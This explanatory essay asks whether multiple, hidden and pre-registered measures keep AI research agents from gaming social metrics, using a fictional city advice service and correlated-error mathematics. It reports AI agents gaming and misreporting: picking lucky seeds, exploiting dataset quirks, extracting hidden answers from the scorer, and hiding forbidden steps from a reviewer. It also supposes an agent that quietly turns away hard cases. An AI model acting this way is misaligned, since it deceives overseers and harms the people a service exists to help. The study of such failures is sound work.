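# Do multiple, hidden and pre-registered measures stop AI agents from gaming social metrics?

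## Social measures, AI research agents and the three defences

An AI research agent is a system that proposes methods, runs experiments and reports results with little human supervision. It typically works in a loop, using the score from each attempt to look for a better method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a version from the AI company Anthropic. Nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 run in parallel, each in an isolated computing environment. Each copy picks an idea, writes the code, trains a model and submits predictions to a separate scoring service, which returns a score. It also posts its findings to a forum that the other copies read. The agents worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supply the labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap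 between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents closed 97% of it in five days, for about $18,000.

The loop worked largely because a computer could grade that problem without human help. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call such tasks crisp: success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria, and on the worst of them human judgement is systematically wrong, so having a person grade the work does not solve the problem. The paper concerns alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they work towards proxies such as honesty tests and then have to judge how far to trust them. Anyone who wants an agent to make people happier, treat them more fairly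 or give them more control has a similar difficulty, though for more ordinary reasons than danger.

### Why social goals are hard to score

The target is the real goal of such a project, for example that people are better off, and no instrument measures it directly. A measure, also called a metric or proxy, is a number that stands in for the target. A social measure records how people fare or how others treat them, such as reported wellbeing, approval, a fairness gap between groups, or how often humans can overrule a system. Gaming means raising a measure in ways that do not improve the target.

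Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists reasons why measures fail to track their goals, and most of them apply to social goals. Outcomes often arrive too late to measure, so evaluators use intermediate outcomes whose link to the final goal nobody has worked out. Self-reports are cheap to collect but inaccurate and easy to falsify, as in Manheim's example of nutrition research, where people misstate what they eat. People may also disagree about the goal itself. A school system may want to produce future scholars, contented adults, employable adults and informed citizens, and these aims often conflict. If a committee chooses a metric without resolving such a disagreement, there may be no metric that correlates positively with what every member wants.

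Take an imaginary city that asks a research agent to redesign its benefits-advice service. Staff tell residents which payments they can claim and help them apply. The agent may rewrite letters, change the order in which staff see people, draft advice, and test each change on a share of the appointments. The target is that residents receive what the law entitles them to and that the service treats them decently along the way. The city scores the agent on four measures:

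- how satisfied residents say they are after an appointment
- how many of them complain
- the gap in successful claims between residents who speak the city's main language and residents who need an interpreter
- how often staff overrule the agent's advice, where fewer overrulings count as better, on the reasoning that staff overrule bad advice.

All four measures are sensible, but each can improve without the service getting better. Residents rate the appointment before they know whether their claim succeeded. Complaints fall if the form is hard to find. The gap closes if the better-served group starts to do worse. Staff stop overruling the agent when its advice is good, but also when every overruling requires a page of written justification.

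### How a score parts from the target

If the scores rise but residents are no better off, the agent may have tried many things and kept the luckiest. We can write the measure as M = G + ε, where G is the target and ε is random error that averages zero. If 150 methods are all equally good, and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring one will on average score about 2.6 standard deviations of ε above its true value, even without any cheating. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents to train small models out of faults such as deception. They warn that their headline number is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. An agent can also select for luck on purpose. Wen and colleagues' agents sometimes tried many random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start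 a training run), kept the best result and used it to train the next generation. Scoring the winner again on fresh cases removes most of this error.

Fresh cases do not help when the agent has found a weakness in the measure itself. On one mathematics test, the same agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, which let them score well without solving the research problem. Similarly, the city's agent might learn to send the satisfaction survey right after a friendly conversation. A second survey of new residents, also sent right after a friendly conversation, would repeat the result, so a different measure would be needed to expose the trick.

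Tampering is a separate problem, in which the agent interferes with the scoring. Some of Anthropic's agents used the scoring service to work out answers that it was meant to keep from them. An agent with write access to the city's complaints database could relabel complaints as enquiries. Choosing better measures does little to prevent this, and the remedy is to keep the agent away from the scorer. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks Anthropic's agents used, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

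Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and threw out the 2.4% in which they found cheating, a figure that leaves out any cheating the monitor missed. Most of the cheating took one of three forms. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which is selection. Others built training data that imitated the test, which exploits a weakness in the measure. Others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer, which is similar to tampering, except that the agent deceives the reviewer without changing the score.

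Economists and social scientists knew that measures could be exploited long before AI agents existed. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, held that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", and Goodhart (2006) kept that wording in examining the euro area. *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the pattern may be genuine, but that it depends on the institutions in force when the data were collected. In the city, most satisfied residents used to be those whose claims had gone well, because nobody was trying to produce satisfaction by other means.

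The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote specifically about social indicators. In the wording that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote, the more that decision-makers use such an indicator, the more it attracts corruption and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" it monitors. This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's, since the service itself gets worse along with the reading. (In the popular slogan that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, "target" is the number people have to hit, and not the real goal.)

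Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four kinds. Regressional failure occurs because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its error, which the pair regard as unavoidable. Extremal failure comes from pushing a measure to values where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Causal failure occurs when intervening on the measure, or on something between it and the goal, breaks the link between them. Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals, who can cause any of the other three. The paper's formal treatment covers a single measure. Manheim and Garrabrant add in a footnote that several measures follow similar dynamics, but they do not derive this, and the case for scoring an agent on many measures depends on how far it is true.

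### Manheim's strategies and the three defences

Manheim offers designers four main strategies against gaming, each with a price.

| Strategy | What the evaluator does | Why gaming gets harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversification | Uses several different measures of the target | Different measures usually call for different behaviour | More complexity; the evaluator has to work out how each measure could be gamed |
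| Secrecy | Keeps the measure from the scored party | There is nothing definite to aim at | Less trust and perceived fairness; the secret wears out |
| Randomisation | Leaves the weights or the choice of measure to chance | Effort spent on any one measure pays less on average | Incentives fit the goal less well, and the result can look unfair |
| Post-hoc specification | Chooses measures or weights after the work is over | The evaluator can spot a gamed measure and discard it | Late feedback, and room for arbitrary or corrupt choices |

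The usual proposals for AI research agents are to score them on several partly independent measures, hide some of those measures, and fix the evaluation protocol before work starts. The first two correspond to what Manheim calls diversification and secrecy. Fixing the protocol early is not one of his four methods, and it looks like the reverse of another, post-hoc specification. Choosing measures late stops the scored party from aiming at them, while committing early stops whoever analyses the results from picking a measure that happened to come out well. A research agent is both the scored party and the analyst, since it does the work and writes the report. Manheim describes ways to get some of both protections. An evaluator can commit beforehand to a list of measures and only drop or reweight items afterwards, or can specify in advance the lottery that will set the weights.

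A metric portfolio scores one agent on several partly independent measures, and an aggregation rule combines them into one verdict. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each fault. For every benchmark they computed the share of possible improvement that a method achieved, (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline), and then took the geometric mean of the shares. Shares of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.675 but a geometric mean of zero, so a method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. If a city used the ordinary average, a surge in satisfaction could offset a wider gap between its two groups of residents. Some fairness criteria cannot all hold at once, so no aggregation rule can satisfy every one.

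A portfolio of measures protects better when the measures fail independently. Averaging them does not reduce common-mode error, which is the error they all share. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI research agents with the same weights and training data may produce many studies that are wrong in the same way, leaving anyone who combines the results too confident. A city would take a similar risk if it had one language model grade satisfaction, fairness and staff control from the same transcripts. The effective number of measures is the number of fully independent measures that would give the same protection as the correlated ones in use.

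Manheim also cautions that testing pupils in more subjects achieves nothing if they cheat on every test. Correlated manipulability means that one easy action raises many measures at once, even if their errors look unrelated on ordinary data.

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, an earlier version of the same work, Manheim (2020) says that secrecy undermines perceived fairness and therefore trust. The law sometimes requires transparency, and public authorities are held to a higher standard of fairness than private firms. People who do not understand the goal have nothing to work towards if the measure is hidden too. Secret measures also become known over time, because participants infer them from the rewards, notice the data collection, or hear about them from a manager whose own standing depends on the results. Manheim advises using a secret measure once and then changing it, as examiners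 do with test papers.

Some of this matters less when a program is being scored, because an opaque appraisal won't make it resign. But the city's advisers have to work within the agent's redesign and residents have to live with the results, so both could reasonably ask what standard the city is applying.

### Held-out data, held-out measures and sealed evaluations

A development measure is one whose scores the agent sees and works to improve. Evaluators can hide either data or a measure from the agent. Held-out data are unseen test cases scored by the development measure, such as residents the city surveys in a district where the agent ran no trials. A held-out measure is a different measure of the same target, whose scores the agent doesn't get, such as a check some months later on whether the money reached people's accounts. An agent that has learned to time the survey to get high scores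 will score just as well in the new district, and only the check on accounts will show that nothing improved.

Wen and colleagues used two kinds of held-out data, one from the same sources as the training examples and one from elsewhere. On the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited quirks of the datasets passed on both. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so the hidden test gradually became practice material. This is feedback leakage, in which a hidden test loses its value as its scores or verdicts reach the agent or guide choices.

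Leakage can also occur when evaluators use a hidden measure to select methods. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per fault from their agents and never mentioned it in the briefing. They then used its scores to choose which leading method to test further. They acknowledge that the benchmark was no longer a clean test for that choice, and they relied on a separate behavioural audit that they had not used to select anything.

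Pre-registration is a dated commitment to the measures, the analysis and the decision rule, made before results exist. It does not require secrecy, so the city could post its plan on its website, where the agent could read it and learn what to aim at. In a sealed evaluation, someone fixes the materials and the protocol, locks them away before the agent starts, and opens them once. This keeps the plan from guiding the agent but brings back the drawbacks of secrecy, at least until the materials are opened.

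Chen and colleagues used parts of both. Before training, each agent wrote a short paper on its method. The system froze the paper before anyone saw a result and later posted it unchanged, so that the agent could not invent a rationale afterwards. The operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out data. The frozen paper committed the agent only to a method, because the researchers chose the measures.

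### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models show what follows if the errors of different measures are related in an assumed way, but not how the errors of real measures are related. Controlled experiments can include a trusted reading of the target, so researchers can see when the score diverges from it, but most social goals have no such reading. Deployed AI systems and public leaderboards involve real incentives, usually without a comparison showing what would have happened under different scoring. Schools, hospitals and polluting firms provide evidence on real social targets under real pressure. However, the people who game those measures fear getting caught and try far fewer strategies than an agent can run in a week. Studies of pre-registration are also mostly about human scientists, and when they compare researchers who registered with researchers who did not, the two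 groups may have differed from the start.

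## Theory: how much protection several measures give when their errors are correlated

Manheim and Garrabrant expected several measures to behave much like a single measure, but did not derive this result. In the simplest case, where the evaluator averages the scores, a short derivation shows that beyond the first few measures, the correlation between their errors matters more than their number.

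### Averaging correlated errors

Suppose an evaluator has J measures of the same target G, and each gives the score G + e, with its own error e. Each error averages zero over the methods that the agent might propose and has standard deviation s. Let r be the average correlation between the errors of two measures. The average score then has an error ē, the mean of the J errors. Its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of J variances, each s², and J(J − 1) covariances, which average rs², all divided by J²:

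Var(ē) = s²(1/J + (J − 1)r/J)

If J measures each have error variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r, the error of their average has variance s²(1 + (J − 1)r)/J. Afrin and Shihab (2026) start from this formula in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, their analysis of AI models that grade other models' answers. If the errors were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be s²/J. The effective number of measures, n, is the number of independent measures that would give the same variance as the J correlated ones, so n = J/(1 + (J − 1)r). At r = 0.4, five measures count as 5/2.6, or about 1.9, and twenty count as 20/8.6, or about 2.3. As J grows, n approaches 1/r, so no number of measures at this correlation can count as more than 2.5.

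The ceiling comes from common-mode error, the part of the error that all the measures share. If each measure's error is the sum of this shared part c and a part u of its own, all independent of each other, then Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and adding measures shrinks only the second term. At r = 0.4, the shared part makes up 40% of each measure's error variance. In the benefits-advice service, residents who have just had a friendly conversation may rate the appointment highly and also complain less, whether or not their claim succeeds. Averaging satisfaction with complaints does not remove that error.

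An evaluator with five measures at r = 0.4 would therefore gain more by halving the correlation, which raises n to 2.8, than by adding any number of similar measures. Errors that tend to go in opposite directions are better still because they partly cancel, so two measures with r = −0.5 count as four independent ones.

Correlations around 0.4 occur among AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a mean error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models (equivalent to 3.5 independent judges) and 0.56 among three leading models from different companies (equivalent to 1.4). The errors of surveys, complaint records and claims data may be more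 or less correlated than those of AI judges.

The average correlation can also obscure a cluster of measures with highly correlated errors. Suppose a language model grades three of five measures from the same transcripts, and the errors of those three have correlation 0.8, while the other two measures have independent errors. The average r is only 0.24, and a plain average of the five counts as 2.6 independent measures. If the evaluator gives the transcript measures about 12% of the weight each and the other two about 32% each, the five count as 3.2. To work out these weights, the evaluator has to estimate every covariance, and reweighting does not reduce an error that all five share.

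A low average correlation does not prove safety either. Hossain and colleagues built a test in which a group of judges with the same bias were wrong together on up to a fifth of the items. Majority decisions became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) has a more hopeful result for reward models, AI models trained to predict which answers people prefer. It proves that as developers average n reward models, the trained system approaches what a perfect reward model would have produced, with a shortfall of order 1/√n. Quadrupling n would roughly halve the shortfall, and there is no ceiling. But the theorem assumes that the reward models are drawn independently from a distribution whose average is exactly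 right, which amounts to setting c to zero, and the paper leaves systematic bias to future work. Reward models trained on the same people's preferences will probably share some of those people's biases, so the formula with a ceiling seems the safer guide. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) has a result similar to that formula for groups of models that answer questions. When every pair of models has the same correlation, adding models lowers the group's error rate to a limit that may be above zero.

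### What a search over many methods adds

The variance describes the error of a method picked at random, but a research agent keeps the highest-scoring of many, so the evaluator needs to know the error of the winner. Afrin and Shihab prove that if an agent picks the best-scoring of K candidates, its score will on average exceed its true quality by no more than

√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the average error and log is the natural logarithm. (Strictly, v is a number that bounds the tails of the error, and for normally distributed errors it equals the variance.) Any error that is the same for every candidate comes on top.

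The winner's error cannot be larger than the largest of the K errors. For any positive number λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the K exponentials. If the tails of the errors are no heavier than those of a normal curve, each exponential averages at most e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound √(2v log K).

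For 150 candidates, roughly the number that Chen and colleagues scored, and s = 1, the bound works out as follows.

| Portfolio | Variance of the average error | Effective number | Bound on overrating, best of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One measure | 1.00 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Five measures, r = 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Twenty measures, r = 0.4 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited measures, r = 0.4 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
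| Five independent measures | 0.20 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

These are upper bounds. In the earlier example of 150 equally good methods, the average overrating was 2.6 on one measure. The same calculation gives 1.9 for five measures whose errors correlate at r = 0.4, and 1.2 for five whose errors are independent.

The bound grows slowly with K, but agents can test a very large number of candidates. Five measures whose errors correlate at r = 0.4 allow as much overrating after about 15,000 candidates as one measure does after 150. With five independent measures, it would take about 76 billion candidates (150⁵). A human team would rarely test 15,000 versions of an advice service, but a group of agents using simulated appointments might.

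The evaluator may also pass over a better candidate. The winner scored at least as high as the truly best candidate, so its true quality is lower by at most the difference in their errors. This doubles the bound, to 6.3 for one measure, 4.6 for five at r = 0.4 and 2.8 for five independent ones. An error that raises every candidate's score equally does not matter here, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

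Everything above depends on the evaluator calibrating the measures to a common scale, using data not used in the search. Otherwise a complaint count that runs from 0 to 400 will outweigh a satisfaction score that runs from 1 to 5.

The errors must also be sub-Gaussian, which means that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal curve. An accurate estimate of the variance does not establish this. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results for a single measure with heavier tails. Selecting harder on the measure keeps helping if the target has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier. Averaging gives limited protection against rare, huge errors. An error of 50 on one of five measures still adds 10 to the average, enough to decide a comparison between methods that differ by one or two points. *The Strong, Weak and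 Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that dependence between the target and the error can matter too. It suggests that combining several measures might weaken Goodhart's law, but leaves the question of how to combine them to later work.

The bound holds even if the candidates depend on each other and the agent chooses each one in light of earlier scores, provided that the errors still average zero and keep the same tails given everything the agent has seen. A research agent is most likely to break this condition, because once it has found a flaw and builds on it, its next candidates will have positive errors on average. For example, after Wen and colleagues' agents had found the most-frequent-answer trick, the errors of later methods that used it no longer averaged zero. The bound is therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of luck on scores, but a poor guide to the effect of exploiting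 a flaw.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

An evaluator needs r to use any of these formulas, and calculating r requires the errors, which means knowing the target. The scores alone are not enough. Suppose all four of the city's measures, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, give a new method of writing letters a score of 0.8. The method's true value may be 0.8, or it may be 0.5 with every measure 0.3 too high. The scores and every statistic the city could compute from them are the same in both cases.

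Afrin and Shihab prove the general version. For any quantity h that varies between candidates and averages zero, adding h to the target and subtracting it from every measure's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Without outside information or a further assumption about how the errors arise, an evaluator cannot tell whether h belongs to the target or to the shared error.

Disagreement between the measures reflects the part of the error that averaging removes. If the measures have no separate biases, their expected squared spread around the average score is s²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J, and this plus the variance of the average error equals s². With five measures and s = 1, disagreement is 0.48 and the remaining error is 0.52 at r = 0.4. At r = 0.9, they are 0.08 and 0.92. A city that sends cases to a human reviewer whenever its measures disagree will therefore catch errors that averaging was already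 reducing and miss those that all the measures share.

Finding the error that the measures share requires an anchor, which is a measurement of the target from outside the portfolio. The city could ask caseworkers from another authority to re-examine a sample of claims and work out what each resident should have received. It could then subtract their answer from each score to see how the errors are correlated.

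However, caseworkers also make mistakes. If the anchor has its own error η, with variance τ², then subtracting the anchor also subtracts η from every measure's apparent error. This shared error looks exactly like common-mode error. It raises the variance of the average error by τ² and leaves the disagreement between measures unchanged. Afrin and Shihab simulated four measures with r = 0.5 and s = 1, for which the true variance of the average error was 0.625. An anchor with an error variance of 1 produced an estimate of 1.626. An evaluator who trusted that estimate would conclude that r was 0.75. It is more dangerous if the anchor shares the measures' bias, because subtracting the anchor then removes that bias from the apparent errors and makes the portfolio look safer than it is.

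Two anchors can fix the first problem. The evaluator subtracts each anchor from the average score separately and takes the covariance of the two differences, whose errors are ē − η₁ and ē − η₂. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the measures' errors, every term that contains an η averages to zero, and only Var(ē) remains. In the simulation, this gave 0.621 to 0.623, however noisy the anchors were.

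Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check and a separate judge, because two similar language models are unlikely to err independently. The city might combine the caseworkers' re-examination with bank records of payments to residents. Two caseworkers who read the same incomplete file would share some errors, which the method would count as common-mode error in the portfolio.

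The correction also needs a lot of data to give a useful guarantee. On a mathematics task with 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee Afrin and Shihab derived from two anchors was too loose to be informative. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Rules for combining the measures

An average is only one way to combine the measures. Here are three imaginary redesigns of the city's service, with each measure rescaled so that 1 is best.

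| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Complaints | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Language gap | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Overrulings | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Mean** | 0.60 | **0.75** | 0.70 |
| **Minimum** | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.60 | 0.55 | **0.67** |
| **All at least 0.5?** | Yes | No | Yes |

B ranks first by the mean, A by the minimum and C by the geometric mean. Under the thresholds, B fails and A and C tie.

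The mean lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another, so an agent does best by working on whichever measure is easiest to raise. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when one goal is harder than another. In one of its settings, adapted here to the city's case, the agent gets a point if the resident's money arrives and a point if the appointment is short. A rushed approach always keeps the appointment short, and the money arrives 10% of the time. With a careful approach, the money arrives 91% of the time, but only 10% of appointments are short. The rushed approach earns 1.10 points on average and the careful one 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that any rule that treats the two measures alike, and gives some credit for succeeding on only one, pushes training towards the rushed approach, even if the system starts out strongly favouring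 the careful one. The proof covers an idealised, averaged version of a common training algorithm.

Their remedy is to give credit for the secondary measure only when the primary one succeeds. The rushed approach then scores 0.20 and the careful one still scores 1.01. The drawback is that if the agent can fake the arrival of the money, the other measure offers no protection. The city also has to decide which measure is primary, and people who disagree about the goal will disagree about that too. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each measure alone and choosing as the primary the one that changes the system's behaviour least, because they expect measures with easy shortcuts to cause large changes.

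Using the minimum would give both approaches 0.10. That removes the incentive to rush, but it also gives the agent no credit for getting the money through after a long appointment. In the table, C's satisfaction and complaints scores could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 without affecting its minimum. An agent facing this rule would try to fake its lowest score, because raising that score by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the verdict, compared with 0.025 under the mean. If one measure is broken and always reads low, it determines every verdict.

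*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean and the minimum are the limits of a single rule, which scores a method as −β log(average of e^(−M/β)), where M stands for the individual scores. An evaluator gets the same result by imagining an adversary who shifts weight towards the low scores, with a penalty set by β for moving away from equal weights. The rule approaches the mean when β is very large and the minimum when β is near zero. At β = 0.2, Method B scores 0.37, A scores 0.60 and C scores 0.61. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the rule becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which penalises disagreement. When there are few measures and β is small, using this formula as an approximation can put a method below its own lowest score.

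Hahami and colleagues recommend using the minimum score when evaluators expect the measures to be arbitrarily wrong in some direction, and note that this discards all the other information. They treat the scores as several estimates of one quantity. But B's score of 0.1 for overrulings may be accurate because staff keep having to correct the agent. In that case, the city would use the minimum because it refuses to trade staff control for satisfaction, whatever it thinks about measurement error.

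One very low score pulls the geometric mean down sharply, so faking an improvement in that score raises the mean a lot. Suppose B's designers require a page of written justification for every overruling, and the overrulings score rises from 0.1 to 0.5. B's geometric mean then rises from 0.55 to 0.82, which puts it first. The ranking also depends on where zero is set. If the city had set its baselines lower, so that every score was 0.2 higher, B would beat A by 0.83 to 0.80 without any change in the service. An agent that can influence the baseline can therefore improve its ranking.

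When each measure has a pass threshold, an agent has no reason to improve a measure it has already passed, and it can keep trying methods until one passes by luck. For example, an agent might try 150 methods whose true scores are all one standard deviation of error below the threshold on each of five measures, with normally distributed errors that are independent between methods. If the errors are also independent between measures, each method has about a 0.01% chance of passing all five, and the chance that at least one of the 150 passes is 1.5%. If the errors on the five measures have a pairwise correlation of 0.4, these chances rise to about 0.9% and 73%. Requiring a method to pass every measure therefore gives much less protection when errors are correlated and the agent can try many methods.

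In Afrin and Shihab's own comparison on mathematics problems, no rule clearly beat the plain mean at selecting correct answers. None of the rules corrects an error that all the measures share. If all of Method A's scores were 0.3 too high, it would score 0.9 on every measure, rank first by the mean, the minimum and the geometric mean, and pass every threshold.

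## Theory: how one action can raise every measure at once

The formulas for averaging measures treat their errors as given, but an agent can create a shared error even if the measures shared none before. It does this by finding one easy action that raises every score without improving the target. A portfolio of measures that allows this has correlated manipulability.

### Actions against measures

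An evaluator can look for this weakness by making a table with the agent's possible actions as rows and the measures as columns. The table below is an example for the imaginary benefits-advice service. Its entries are plausible guesses, and a plus means that the measure looks better.

| Action | Satisfaction | Complaints | Language gap | Overrulings | Residents better off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
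| Send the survey right after a friendly conversation | + | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Hide the complaints form | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | No |
| Require a page of justification for each overruling | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | No |
| Offer an interpreter at every first appointment | + | + | + | + | Yes |
| Quietly turn away hard cases | + | + | + | + | No |

Each of the first three tricks raises only one measure, so the agent would have to combine several of them to do well on the whole portfolio. The actions in the last two rows raise the same measures as each other. If the increases are also similar in size, no aggregation rule can distinguish the two actions, and the agent has an incentive to choose the cheaper one, which is turning people away rather than paying for interpreters.

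In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out exactly when such a portfolio fails. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort between actions, and each action contributes to each measure at a known rate. The agent cares only about getting the best verdict.

Their classroom example has two measures, a test and homework. In its simplest version, an hour of studying adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework. If the teacher counts only the test, cheating on it earns more than studying, 3 points to 2. If the two measures count equally, studying earns 4 points an hour and either kind of cheating earns 3. Adding the second measure makes studying the better choice, even though a student can still raise either score faster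 by cheating.

Suppose the student can steal both sets of answers at once, which adds 3 points an hour to each measure. Forty minutes of theft raises both scores as much as an hour of studying, and the student can use the other twenty minutes to raise them further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some mix of other actions keeps every measure at least as high for less effort, the agent will put no effort into the action the evaluator wants. This holds for any rule under which higher scores never lead to a worse verdict and there is always some measure worth raising. It also holds when the lowest score decides the verdict, because the agent can spread the effort it saves over all the measures. Pass thresholds differ slightly because an agent that would pass either way may not care how, but faking still takes less effort.

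They also prove the converse. If no lower-effort mix exists, the evaluator can find a weighted sum of the measures that makes the wanted action the agent's best choice. So in this model, if every weighted sum fails, a more elaborate way of combining the same measures will fail too.

A portfolio can fail even if no single trick raises every measure. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, 24 minutes of each would match an hour of studying on both measures, with 12 minutes to spare. An evaluator therefore has to check combinations of rows as well as single rows. This calculation is routine in the model, where the evaluator has a complete table, but a research agent's job is to find actions that nobody has listed.

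### A service that turns away its hard cases

Suppose 1,000 residents apply to the advice service. Group A speaks the city's main language and has 450 easy cases and 50 hard ones. Group B needs interpreters and has 350 easy cases and 150 hard ones. In both groups, the service succeeds in 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones.

The service therefore helps 405 + 20 = 425 people in group A, or 85%, and 315 + 60 = 375 in group B, or 75%. The agent then changes the intake form so that the service quietly stops taking hard cases. The service now accepts 450 people from A and 350 from B, and helps 90% of those it accepts from each group.

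| | All cases accepted | Hard cases turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate among accepted cases | 80% | 90% |
| Gap between the groups' success rates | 10 points | 0 points |
| Unresolved cases | 200 | 80 |
| **People helped** | **800** | **720** |
| Share of all 1,000 applicants helped | 80% | 72% |
| Gap between the groups, counting all applicants | 10 points | 18 points |

The three measures at the top of the table all improve, and the gap between the groups disappears. But 80 people who would have received help no longer do, and 60 of them are in group B. The service hasn't become better at handling cases. Turning people away would probably improve the satisfaction and overruling measures too, because residents without an appointment don't get a survey and staff never see the agent's advice on their cases.

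A success rate with a fixed denominator falls when the agent turns people away. If the city divides the number of people helped by the number who applied, the rate falls from 80% to 72%. The rate is 81% for group A and 63% for group B, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 18. This measure would therefore belong in the portfolio even if it were noisy and closely correlated with the ordinary success rate.

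An agent that discourages people from applying would shrink the new denominator as well. To catch that, the city would need a count that the agent can't affect, such as an estimate from tax records of how many households are entitled to a payment.

### Why ordinary data does not reveal the problem

As long as the service accepts everyone, the success rate among accepted cases equals the success rate among all applicants. Even years of past records would not show the city that the two could move in opposite directions.

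The same point applies to error correlations. Write the error of measure i as

e_i = u_i + b_i a

where u_i is its ordinary error, a is the amount of some gaming action, and b_i is how strongly that action inflates the measure. If nobody takes the action, a is always zero and only the ordinary errors affect the correlations. Once the agent takes it, the average score rises by a times the average of the b_i, and adding more measures that respond in the same way doesn't reduce this.

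Suppose five measures have independent ordinary errors with a standard deviation of 1, and every b_i is 1. In the past, the value of a varied by accident, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total errors then have a correlation of about 0.01, and the five measures count as 4.8 independent ones. If the agent raises a to 3, every measure rises by 3, and so does their average. If 150 methods were scored on five independent measures, luck could be expected to inflate the best method's average by 1.4, which is less than half as much.

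*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this change into its definition of reward hacking, the usual term for gaming by an AI system trained on a score. The definition starts from a base policy, the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind. A measure is a proxy if it correlates positively with the target under that policy. An agent optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it does worse on the target than the base policy did. The advice agent fits this definition because the measures tracked the target while the service accepted everyone, and the service now helps fewer people than before.

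They also prove a limit on how much harm optimisation can do:

ΔG ≥ (1/ρ)(ΔM − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))

Here ΔG and ΔM are the changes in the target and the measure from their levels under the base policy, in standard deviations. ρ is the correlation between the measure and the target, unlike r in the earlier formulas, which was the correlation between two errors. χ² measures how far the agent has moved from ordinary behaviour. For each combination of situation and action, the new frequency is squared and divided by the old frequency, and χ² is the sum of these results minus 1.

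Suppose ρ is 0.8, and the service used to turn away 10 applicants in 1,000, all with hard cases. If the agent turns away all 200 hard cases, χ² is 3.8, and the theorem guarantees an improvement in the target only if the measure rises by more than 1.2 standard deviations. If the service used to turn away one applicant in 1,000, the measure would have to rise by more than 3.8 standard deviations. If the service never turned anyone away, χ² is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

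An evaluator can treat the average of a portfolio as one measure and apply the theorem to it. Adding measures with independent noise brings ρ closer to 1, which tightens the guarantee for behaviour that already occurs, but there is still no guarantee for a new action, even if ρ is 0.99.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated settings, each with a measure that correlated with the target under ordinary behaviour. In one, an AI controls a few cars among many human-driven ones near a motorway junction. The measure is average speed and the target is short journeys. Ordinary driving scored −2,280 on the target, an agent trained only on speed scored −57,380, and one trained on the target scored −930. The target also got worse in the other four settings, which included insulin dosing and pandemic restrictions.

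The proposed remedy is to penalise the agent for moving away from the base policy. With this penalty, trained agents did better on the target than ordinary behaviour did in all five settings, and the traffic agent scored −1,150. But this was with the best of several penalty strengths, and a city that can't observe its target would struggle to choose the right one. The penalty also discourages new methods that work, which is a serious drawback if the agent's purpose is to invent them.

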